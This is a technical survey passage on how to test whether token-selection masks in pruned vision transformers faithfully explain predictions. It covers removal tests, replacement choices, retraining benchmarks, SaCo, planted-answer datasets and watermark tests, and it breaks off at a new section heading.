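Selecting patches by attention removes most of the training incentive to encode the class in the selection, because training does not directly reward Top-K for choosing one set of patches over another. The selection could still reveal the class by accident. Deep in the network, the class token already holds evidence about the class, so its attention may fall in different places for different classes, and layers trained with these masks could learn to use that pattern.

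### Classifying from the mask alone

A direct check is to erase the content of the patches and try to predict the model's answer from the mask alone. Jacovi and Goldberg did this for text classifiers by training a second network only on the pattern of selected and unselected words.

For one jointly trained system, the pattern predicted the decision on IMDB film reviews 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On news articles in four categories, the figures for two jointly trained systems were 41.4% and 42.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately, reached 35.4% on the news articles, so masks can be informative even with separate training. These results show that the masks contain information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, they don't show that the predictors used it.

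These experiments, like those of Jethani and colleagues and of Ellinson and colleagues, did not use pruned vision transformers, so they do not show how common encoding is in token pruning. A reader with access to a pruned model could adapt the check by training a small classifier to predict the model's answer from each image's mask, a 14 by 14 grid of zeros and ones, and then testing the classifier on new images.

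Guessing among 1,000 equally common classes gives 0.1% accuracy, but a higher score from the masks alone would not prove that the choice of patches encodes the model's answer. Masks that simply cover the object also differ between classes, because a giraffe has a different outline from a snake. A fairer comparison would use masks of the same size made from human-drawn object outlines. If the model's own masks predicted its answers much better than these did, their shape would contain information beyond the shape of the object.

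The reader could test whether the network uses that information by recording the mask from a photograph of a gull and imposing it on an image in which every patch is the same average grey. The mask has to be imposed because the selector would choose different patches for a grey image. The class token would also come from the grey image, so the mask would be the only link to the gull. If gull masks consistently raised the probability of "gull" and other masks did not, the network would be using the mask to classify the image.

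A grey image is unlike anything in the training data, so a negative result could mean only that the network fails on such images. Applying gull masks to photographs of other classes would be a useful second test. Even if both tests were negative, the selector might still have determined the class and kept patches whose content fits it. Detecting this would require changing the discarded patches and rerunning the selector.

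## How is faithfulness tested by removing patches?

A removal test deletes some patches and measures how the model's output changes. If the model based its answer on the patches the mask keeps, it should give the same answer from those patches alone and become less confident without them. The test involves no human judgement of relevance, as Jacovi and Goldberg require for measuring faithfulness. But the result depends on what replaces the deleted patches and which other masks the experimenter compares.

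### The procedure and its two scores

To test a mask, an experimenter:

1. runs the model on the whole image and records the predicted class and its probability;
2. picks one pruning stage and counts the patches that its mask keeps;
3. decides what will replace the removed patches;
4. runs the model on the kept patches alone, and then on the discarded patches alone;
5. repeats step 4 with control masks that keep the same number of patches;
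6. repeats all of this on many images and averages the differences between the mask and each control.

The test follows the class that the model predicted, even if the prediction was wrong, because the mask has to explain that prediction.

Let x be the whole image, ŷ the predicted class and S the set of kept patches. Step 4 then gives two scores:

sufficiency drop = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | only S)

necessity drop = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | everything except S)

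A small sufficiency drop means that the kept patches are nearly enough to produce the model's answer, and a large necessity drop means that the model needed them. DeYoung and colleagues use the same two differences for text in ERASER, but call the second one comprehensiveness.

If a pruning model's selector still runs in step 4, it may select new patches from the altered image. To test the recorded mask, the experimenter has to switch the selector off and impose the mask directly.

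### An example with three controls

Suppose a model gives "gull" a probability of 0.90, and its mask keeps 60 of 196 patches. The table uses invented numbers to compare this mask with three controls of the same size. Both rectangles are 6 patches high and 10 wide.

| 60 patches | Probability with only these | Sufficiency drop | Probability without these | Necessity drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's mask | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
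| Scattered at random (average of many draws) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Rectangle at a random position (average of all 45) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Rectangle in the centre | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The model's mask does much better than scattered patches, with a necessity drop 0.52 larger, but it leads the centred rectangle by only 0.08 in necessity and 0.04 in sufficiency. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a rectangle placed without using the image does almost as well. On one image, leads this small could be due to chance, but a consistent lead over thousands of images would be evidence that the mask picks out something more specific than the centre.

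The test includes a random rectangle because removing a connected region affects accuracy differently from removing scattered patches, even when both are chosen without using the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed parts of the CUB bird photographs and retrained a classifier on what was left. Accuracy was 71% with half of the pixels removed at random, but 28% with a single random rectangle of the same total area removed. A rectangle can hide the whole bird, while scattered gaps leave some of each part visible. Pruning masks often form connected regions, so they can easily beat scattered patches in a necessity test without being faithful.

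### Why a binary mask has no deletion curve

Researchers designed most removal tests for heatmaps, which rank the patches by importance. A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as patches are removed, from most to least important. An insertion curve plots the same probability as patches are added to an empty image in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

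Suppose removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the patches in the heatmap's order lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.29. If a random order lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, the area is 0.54, so the heatmap's order is much better than chance.

A binary mask does not rank the patches within the 60 kept or within the 136 discarded. In the gull example, it fixes only one point between the two ends of the deletion curve, a probability of 0.35 after removing 31% of the patches. The rest of the curve depends on how the software breaks ties. If it removes tied patches from the top of the image downwards, the area under the curve may depend on which parts of the gull are higher in the image. Three pruning stages are somewhat better, since they sort the patches into four levels and fix three points.

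For a single mask, it is better to report both scores at the mask's own size. The controls must match that size, because size alone can produce good scores. For example, a mask that keeps all 196 patches has a sufficiency drop of 0 and usually a very large necessity drop, but it explains nothing. Methods such as ATS and IA-RED² keep a different number of patches in each image, so their controls must match the mask size for each image.

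### What should replace a removed patch?

A convolutional network needs a complete image, so the experimenter has to paint over whatever the test removes. Black is a popular choice, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that it can mislead. They blacked out 16-by-16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As they blacked out more patches, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, its predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. The predictions also changed quickly when the least prominent patches were removed first, so the loss of important content was not the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this effect of the replacement itself missingness bias.

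A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they dropped the unwanted tokens instead. They did this after adding the position vectors and before the first block, which is a form of early masking. ViT-S often kept its original answer with large parts of the image missing, and when the answer changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

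This comparison changes both the network and the way patches are removed, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches blacked out. ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50 with either method, so much of its advantage came from the architecture. Dropping tokens still worked better than blacking out patches, so it is the better choice for a vision transformer.

Black patches can still cause serious errors in a vision transformer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-CX*, describe a photograph that ViT-B, the standard "Base" model, classified as a goldfish with probability 0.998. When they blacked out the fish and left the background, the probability was still 0.973, apparently because the black area had the shape of a goldfish. Adding random noise to the black area lowered the probability to 0.005, while adding the same noise to the original photograph lowered it only to 0.991.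 A necessity test with black patches would have indicated that the model did not need the fish.

Blur has the opposite weakness, because it leaves some of the content in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the classes apart by eye after blurring entire photographs. Blurring can therefore make the necessity drop too small and make the kept patches look more sufficient than they are.

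A learned vector, like the one Nalmpantis and colleagues use, can represent a missing patch if the network was trained to treat it that way. Without that training, any fixed vector is another unfamiliar input to the network.

Dropping tokens adds no false colours or textures, but the remaining tokens keep their positions, so dropping all the gull's patches leaves a gap with the rough outline of a gull. Xie and colleagues used black pixels, so their result does not show whether a network can recognise an object from such a gap. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping tokens and claims that this causes no missingness bias, giving as examples several partly masked images that a vision transformer still classifies correctly. The claim is too strong in general, because a network that has always received 196 tokens may respond oddly when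 it receives only 20.

The choice of replacement can determine whether a test can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Jain and colleagues showed this with LIME, a method that switches parts of an image on and off many times and estimates how much each part contributes to the answer. They removed the patches ranked highest by four explanations: one from the tested model, one from an identical model trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture (ResNet-50 or ViT-S), and a random one. When they blacked out patches in ResNet-50, the answers changed at about the same rate for all four. When they dropped tokens in ViT-S, removing patches according to the model's own explanation had the largest effect, followed by the explanation from the ViT-S with a different random start. The ResNet-50 and random explanations had little effect.

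The twin model would also be a useful control for pruning masks. A mask of the same size from a second pruned model shows how well a mask can score when it reflects the task and the image but not the particular model being tested. If it scores as well as the tested model's own mask, the test gives no evidence that the latter is specific to that model.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) tested whether a vision transformer gives sensible probabilities when patches are missing. They removed random patches using several methods and measured how much the class probabilities differed from those for the full image. Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. With more missing, the probabilities became increasingly distorted in networks without special training, even when the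 missing tokens received no attention, which has the same effect as dropping them.

Their remedy was to fine-tune a copy of the network on random masks. If f is the original network and g is the copy, training minimises the average of

D_KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_s) )

where x_s is the image with only the patches in the random set s, and D_KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. For each image, the procedure first draws the number of visible patches, with every number equally likely, and then draws the patches. The copy therefore sees nearly empty images as often as nearly complete ones. Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X, which hides each part with a 50% chance, would rarely see either. Ideally, g learns to output the average of f's predictions over all images that share the visible patches.

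After fine-tuning, hiding tokens from attention and setting patches to zero worked about equally well, and both worked better than any method without fine-tuning. This suggests that how patches are removed matters much less once a network has been trained with missing patches.

Jain and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They retrained ViT-S with half of the patches dropped and found that removing patches changed its predictions about as often as the original's, so they considered retraining unnecessary for vision transformers. The two studies used different models and datasets, and Jain and colleagues counted changed predictions, while Covert and colleagues mainly compared probabilities. Sufficiency and necessity drops are differences in probability, and pruning masks often discard more than half of the patches, so the warning from Covert and colleagues is more relevant here. But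 a fine-tuned copy is a different network, so results for it may not hold for the original. Reporting results for both networks would show whether the conclusion depends on which one is tested.

Covert and colleagues used their fine-tuned network to estimate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the probability when the patch joins a set of other visible patches:

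φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(s and i) − v(s)] / C(d−1, |s|)

The sum runs over all sets s that do not contain patch i, v is the probability of the class with only that set visible, d is the number of patches, and C(d−1, |s|) is the number of such sets of the same size as s. Suppose an image has two patches, each showing a dog, and the probability of "dog" is 0.9 with either or both visible and 0 with neither. Removing one dog from the full image doesn't change the probability, but each dog has a Shapley value of (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. With 196 patches there are too many sets to evaluate them all, so ViT Shapley trains a second vision transformer to estimate the values directly.

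The table gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves for four ways of ordering the patches. ImageNette is a set of ten ImageNet classes, and MURA contains X-rays of bones and joints. Grad-CAM is a common heatmap method that measures how sensitive the class score is to the features at each location.

| Order | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
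|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Class token's attention in the last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

Attention's insertion score of 0.962 on ImageNette is only slightly higher than the 0.951 for a random order (last row). Even a random order scored well because the fine-tuned network could recognise these large objects from almost any patches. Deletion separated the methods much better. The attention ranking, which resembles the one used in Top-K pruning, was clearly better than a random order at finding patches whose removal hurt the network's prediction, but much worse than ViT Shapley.

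ViT Shapley has an advantage in these tests because its training target is an average over removals in the same fine-tuned network. Covert and colleagues therefore also measured how accuracy fell when a separately trained network classified the images, and ViT Shapley still performed best.

### Retraining on the altered images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a more drastic way to make gaps familiar to the network. The experimenter removes the pixels that the explanation marks as most important from every training and test image, then trains five new networks on the altered training images for each explanation method and each share of pixels removed. If their accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

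ROAR therefore measures what a new network can still learn, whereas faithfulness concerns what the original network used. If two parts of an image are equally informative, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network relied on only one.

The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so removing what it marks leaves a gap on the object's side, and the retrained network can read the class from the gap. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

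To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks of one heatmap method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the problem with the identity

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the altered image, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. ROAR's accuracy reflects the left-hand side. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the gaps are obvious, the mask adds nothing and the third term is 0, so all of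 the shape's information counts towards the result.

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the gaps hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12, and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so a method's rank in one order did not predict its rank in the other. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which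 cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

ROAD's fill relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. It probably also works less well for token-selection masks, which remove whole 16-by-16 patches and often large connected areas. Averaging distant neighbours would fill such an area with a smooth blur that a network could easily recognise.

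Vision transformers allow another remedy, which is to retrain the network without position vectors so that it cannot tell where the gaps are. When Covert and colleagues ran ROAR in the usual way, several heatmap methods did better than ViT Shapley at marking pixels whose removal lowered accuracy. When they retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley caused the fastest loss of accuracy when only a few patches were missing. This suggests that the network had been using the position of ViT Shapley's gaps to infer the class.

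Song and colleagues found a fault that ROAD does not correct. Blurring a heatmap before using it to remove pixels can't add any information about the model, yet it improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD score in 78 of 81. The blurred maps produced gaps that were more connected, which remove more of what a network needs, as with the random rectangle. Across the original heatmap methods, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

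When a pruning mask follows an object's outline, the outline may reveal the class and make the mask look less faithful than it is, while the mask's connected shape makes it look more faithful. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient

Deletion tests remove patches cumulatively, so the least important patches are removed only after almost everything else is gone. Wu and colleagues argue that this mixes up the effects of different parts of the image. Their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) removes one group of pixels at a time and puts it back before removing the next.

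The experimenter sorts the pixels by their heatmap scores and divides them into K groups of equal size, G₁ to G_K, starting with the highest scores. Let s(Gᵢ) be the sum of the scores in a group, and let Δ(Gᵢ) be the fall in the predicted class's probability when the image's average colour replaces that group alone. The coefficient compares every pair of groups:

F = Σ cᵢⱼ [s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)] / Σ [s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)], summed over all i < j

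where cᵢⱼ is 1 if Δ(Gᵢ) ≥ Δ(Gⱼ) and −1 otherwise. A pair counts in the heatmap's favour if the group with the higher score also has at least as large an effect, and the pair's weight is the difference between the scores. F ranges from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group correctly ranks above the other two, which adds 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third are in the wrong order, which subtracts 0.2. The weights add up to 1, so F = 0.6.

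Wu and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods on three vision transformers and three datasets. Random scores got a SaCo close to 0 on every dataset, as they should, but on four cumulative measures they sometimes did better than established methods. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the confidence by more than 0.9 for two heatmap methods and for random scores, so removing more pixels could do little to distinguish them. The cumulative measures also disagreed with one another. Integrated Gradients was the best method on the three that removed important pixels first and the worst on the one that removed unimportant pixels first.

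The results are relevant to selection by attention because raw attention was only weakly related to how much each part of the image mattered. With ten groups on ImageNet, the last layer's attention scored 0.18, and attention combined across all layers scored 0.25. Including gradients, which measure how the predicted class's score responds to the attention weights, raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.46.

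The scores depend on K. The best of these methods scored 0.60 with 5 groups, 0.46 with 10 and 0.37 with 20, so results with different numbers of groups are not comparable. SaCo correlated only weakly with the four cumulative measures (0.18 to 0.22), while those measures correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. This shows that SaCo measures something different, but not that it measures faithfulness better. SaCo also replaces pixels with a flat colour, so missingness bias can affect each Δ.

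For a binary mask, SaCo reduces to counting pairs of patch groups. Every kept patch has a score of 1 and every discarded patch a score of 0, so a comparison between two kept groups or two discarded groups has zero weight. Pairs of one kept and one discarded group all have equal weight. If the mask keeps 30% of the patches and K is 10, there are three kept groups, seven discarded groups and 21 such pairs. If the kept group has the larger effect in 18 of them, F = (18 − 3)/21 ≈ 0.71.

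This is a useful check of whether kept patches tend to matter more than the same number of discarded ones. But F would also be 0.71 if removing the winning groups had an effect only 0.001 larger, because the formula doesn't include the size of the effect. Patches with equal scores are grouped arbitrarily, so the experimenter should average over several random groupings. A group that contains both kept and discarded patches gets an intermediate score that has no meaning for the mask.

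SaCo also never tests the kept patches alone or removes them all at once, so it does not measure whether the mask as a whole is sufficient or necessary. In the photograph with two dogs, removing either dog may have almost no effect, and F would then depend on tiny differences. SaCo is better suited to the scores that a pruning model uses to make its mask, such as attention weights or the informative scores in IA-RED².

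### Keeping only the top 10%

The sufficiency measure in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, from April 2026, suits binary masks better. With all but the top 10% of patches blacked out, it is

TCC = p(ŷ | top 10%) / p(ŷ | x)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, token contribution consistency (TCC) is 0.5. The order of patches within the top 10% does not matter, and every method keeps the same number of patches, so the same calculation works for a mask of any size.

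The table shows results for 800 ImageNet images, four from each of 200 classes, with four sizes of vision transformer. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. The paper's own method, DAP, does the same but gives more weight to patches that Grad-CAM marks as important. LeGrad uses the gradients of the class score with respect to attention.

| Method | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
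|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.273 | 0.322 |
| DAP | 0.117 | 0.380 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| LeGrad | 0.121 | 0.371 | 0.648 | 0.773 |

With the large model, the 20 or so patches chosen by DAP preserved almost three quarters of the original probability. The differences between methods on the same model suggest that the choice of patches mattered. But scores also rose with model size for all three methods, and larger models may be better at classifying from a few patches surrounded by black. The comparison includes no random or centred selection of 10% of the patches, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.733 depended on choosing the right ones.

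The other results in the paper show why a sufficiency score is not enough. On the base model, DAP and a method called CDAM had similar areas under the insertion curve, at 0.755 and 0.745. Under the deletion curve, where lower is better, DAP's area was 0.249 and CDAM's was 0.484. Inserting the patches that CDAM ranked highly supported the model's answer almost as well, but removing them damaged it much less.

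Monte Carlo Token Pruning (Wyatt and colleagues, also 2026) averages each token's effect over many random sets instead of testing a single fixed set.

### Why a pruned model passes its own test

Sufficiency tests have a further problem when the mask comes from a pruned model. Suppose DynamicViT classifies an image and 67 of 196 patches remain at the end. Testing sufficiency by removing the other 129 tokens at the stages where the model already drops them would repeat the original computation exactly, so the sufficiency drop would be 0 whichever patches the mask kept. A model that drops tokens at random would get a perfect score, even though its masks don't depend on the image. Hiding the discarded patches from iFAM's predictor also changes nothing, because the predictor never received them.

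The test becomes informative for DynamicViT if the experimenter removes the discarded patches at the input and imposes the recorded mask. The content of those patches then cannot reach other tokens in the first blocks, so the drop in probability partly reflects how much the answer depended on that content.

Even then, the result is partly circular, because the model has learned to classify from the patches its selector keeps. One term in DynamicViT's loss, L_KL, comes close to rewarding a small sufficiency drop. A good result may therefore show only that training succeeded.

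In experiments by Liang and colleagues, training recovered most of the accuracy that DeiT-S had lost to Top-K pruning at a keep rate of 0.5, at least partly because the network learned to classify images without the dropped patches.

This adaptation can make the comparison with control masks unfair. The pruned network has trained on masks from its own selector, and a random rectangle may be unlike any of them. The rectangle may therefore score worse because its shape is unfamiliar, not because its patches are less relevant. Fine-tuning a copy of the network on random masks of every size would make the comparison fairer, but almost any set of patches may then be sufficient for that copy, as with the random order on ImageNette.

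The experimenter could also apply the mask to the original, unpruned network to test whether the kept patches contain enough evidence for a network trained on whole images. This test does not establish what drove the pruned model's decision, because pruning may have changed how the network classifies.

A necessity test is less circular, because no term in these training objectives rewards the model for failing without its kept patches. But the pruned network has rarely had to classify images with those patches removed, so the unfamiliar input can inflate the drop in performance.

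The most direct test is to change what the discarded patches show and rerun the whole model, which leaves no gaps in the image. Suppose the probability of "gull" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when forest replaces the sea in those patches. The discarded patches then influenced the decision, even if the mask's sufficiency drop was 0. If the selector still keeps the same patches, the influence must have passed through the tokens before pruning. If it keeps different ones, rerunning the new image with the original mask would show how much of the change came from the selection. The swap can create an unnatural picture, so the experimenter also needs images in which the right patches are known in advance.

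## Does a mask find the right patches when these are known in advance?

In a planted-answer test, the experimenter builds images whose correct label depends only on certain patches, trains a model on them, and checks whether the explanation marks those patches. The test removes no patches, so the result does not depend on what replaces them. It also does not rely on human judgements of which parts of an image matter.

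But these images are much simpler than photographs, where evidence is spread out and often redundant, so a method that passes may still fail on real images. The test also assumes that the model relies on the planted patches, which correct answers alone do not prove.

### How Vision DiffMask fits a mask

Nalmpantis and colleagues tested Vision DiffMask, their method for fitting a mask to a trained vision transformer, on a task built so that the right patches were known in advance. The method adds 14 small networks, called gates, to a 12-block model. Two gates take the patch tokens before the first block, one without position vectors and one with them, and the other 12 each take the output of a different block. Every gate also receives the patch's original token.

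For each patch, each gate outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the mask value zᵢ is the product of all 14. A single gate can therefore remove a patch by outputting 0, and even 14 values of 0.95 give a product of only 0.49. The method then builds a new input

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

where xᵢ is the original patch and b is the learned replacement vector, which is the same for every patch and every image. The unchanged classifier processes this new input, and training adjusts the gates and b to

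minimise the number of patches with zᵢ ≠ 0, subject to D_KL(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

where y and ŷ are the class probabilities for the original and masked images. The margin m was 0.1. With two classes, this would let a probability of 0.99 fall to about 0.87. In practice, training minimises the number of kept patches plus λ(D_KL − m), and the weight λ rises whenever the difference exceeds the margin.

During training, the gates' outputs are partly random, so the method tries different masks. Afterwards it uses the gates' expected values, which could produce a graded heatmap, but most patches end up clearly kept or hidden.

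Training was unstable, with the same settings working from some random starting points and failing from others. The gates could end up hiding the whole image if the first masks hid too much, or nothing if they hid too little. Nalmpantis and colleagues therefore chose settings that hid about 30% of the patches at the start.

### Counting red patches

To create a test with known answers, Nalmpantis and colleagues coloured a random number of squares in a 3 by 3 grid red and gave the rest a random mix of six other colours. They trained a vision transformer to count the red squares, and it was 100% accurate on new grids. Since there are always nine squares, the model could count the red ones or subtract the number of others from nine. They therefore accept either the red squares or the other squares as a correct explanation. They argue that a larger set would include unnecessary squares and that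 a smaller set would not be enough to determine the count.

The Vision DiffMask paper compares its method with Grad-CAM, attention rollout and a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that traces a prediction back through a transformer's layers. It reports that Vision DiffMask marked one of the two accepted sets of patches for every input, while the other methods sometimes marked neither. But it supports this with a figure showing a few example grids and gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

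The task is also tiny, with nine squares of plain colour and a classifier that took one minute to train. A method could succeed here and still fail on a photograph with 196 patches and an object without a sharp boundary.

A more basic problem is that the accepted sets describe what solves the task, which may differ from what the network used. Suppose the network gives each red square a value of 1 and every other square a value of 0, then averages all nine. With four red squares, the average is 4/9, which the final layer converts to the answer "four". Every square affects the average, and dropping a non-red one changes it to 4/8, halfway between the values for four and five. A map that marked all nine squares would be a reasonable account of this computation, but the test would reject it.

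The replacement vector makes the test even easier for Vision DiffMask. If the classifier treats the vector as a square that is not red, the count stays right only when all the red squares remain visible, so the smallest successful mask keeps only those. If the classifier treats the vector as a red square, the smallest successful mask keeps only the other squares. Both masks match an accepted answer, regardless of how the network counts. The result therefore shows that training met its objective of finding a small sufficient set, but gives little evidence of how the network counts.

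### Results on photographs

Nalmpantis and colleagues also ran removal tests on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer that was 98.75% accurate. The table gives the areas under the curves produced by removing patches in order of importance. "Change" is the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after removal.

| Removal order and measure | Better | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer, Gur and Wolf |
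|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first, change | Higher | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| Most important first, accuracy | Lower | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| Least important first, change | Lower | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Least important first, accuracy | Higher | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |

Vision DiffMask was clearly the best at finding patches that the model could do without, which is close to what it was trained to do. When the most important patches were removed first, it came third of four on both measures.

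Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the mask's hard boundaries, which leave the kept patches almost unranked. In their example, Vision DiffMask marks a whole aeroplane, while attention rollout concentrates on the fins. Removing the fins first probably harms the prediction more than removing an arbitrary part of the aeroplane. The general point is sound, since a deletion curve needs a ranking, but the example fits the table poorly because attention rollout did worse than Vision DiffMask on both these measures.

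### Synthetic birds with removable parts

A network can solve a planted task without using everything the designer planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly left out the central objects would have scored lower for omitting them.

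They solved this by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which of those colours is most common. They built convolutional and simpler networks this way, but no vision transformers. The approach could test a mask fitted to a finished model. It is less suitable for a pruning model, because setting the selector's weights by hand would remove the learned behaviour that the test is meant to examine.

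*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) weakens the assumption about the network instead. Its rendered images show 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations occur, so a few parts are often enough to identify a species, and several different sets of parts may each be enough. A network that classifies a bird correctly must have used at least one of these sets, unless it guessed. The explanation is scored on the sufficient set it covers best. If the tail and wings form the only sufficient set and the explanation marks the tail and feet, it scores 0.5.

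An explanation that marked the whole bird would score 1 on the first measure, so a second measure gives the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves unmarked. Hesse and colleagues counted an item as unimportant if the score for the class fell by less than 5% when they rendered the scene again without it. The network had been trained on images of birds with missing parts, so these images resembled its training data.

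The table shows results for ViT-B, which was 98% accurate. The last column compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the effect of removing each one. A value of 0.5 means no correlation.

| Method | Covers a sufficient set | Leaves out unimportant items | Ranks parts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.85 | not applicable |
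| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Small gaps in the first column mean little. When Hesse and colleagues retrained ViT-B from a different random start, the scores of the two methods they checked changed by 0.05 and 0.07.

LIME's row is the most relevant to pruning, because Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a binary map and counted a part as important if enough of its pixels were marked. The same procedure would work for a token-selection mask, although a single 16-by-16 patch might cover both the beak and an eye. They tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method, none of which included a pruned vision transformer.

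Few other benchmarks come this close to testing whether a mask finds the right patches. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier benchmarks, and only *FunnyBirds* combines vision transformers with synthetic images. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) adapts the idea to photographs by painting over parts of real objects, and compares seven explanation methods for vision transformers.

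### Composite images, watermarks and triggers

Another way to know the right patches in advance is to join photographs of different classes into a grid. An explanation for "gull" should highlight the gull's photograph. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) uses 250 grids of 2 by 2 photographs, shrunk to the standard input size, and *DAVE* (2026) uses a grid test for a recent explanation method.

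This test suits class-specific heatmaps better than pruning masks. A pruning model makes one mask per stage for the whole image, whichever class the reader asks about. A model that kept the main object in all four photographs would be pruning sensibly but would score poorly.

Scoring can also unfairly favour a binary mask. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap lies on the object. When several pixels tie for highest, a widely used version counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. All kept patches in a binary mask are tied, so a mask that keeps 67 patches would score a hit if one of them touched the object.

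A planted watermark tests whether an explanation reveals a spurious cue. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a watermark to 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then trained convolutional networks to tell the animals apart. The networks' performance fell when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they used it. All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark, so they appeared to pass the test.

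But the methods also highlighted the watermark when it was equally common on cats and dogs, and even when no training image contained it. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had indicated the class in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, gave similar maps.

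A test of pruning masks would therefore need a second model trained with an uninformative watermark. If both models keep the watermark equally often, its presence in the mask is no evidence that the first model uses it as a spurious cue. However, even the uninformative watermark may affect the computation. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may use it to work out what the covered part of the animal looks like.

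We can be more certain what drove the output when the model has a backdoor trigger. An attacker trains the model to misclassify any image that contains a certain small patch, and adding or removing the patch shows whether it causes the error. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), heatmaps for vision transformers clearly highlighted the trigger, while those for convolutional networks missed it. The heatmaps came from a different method for each kind of network, so the architecture may not explain the difference.

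### Digits hidden among noise

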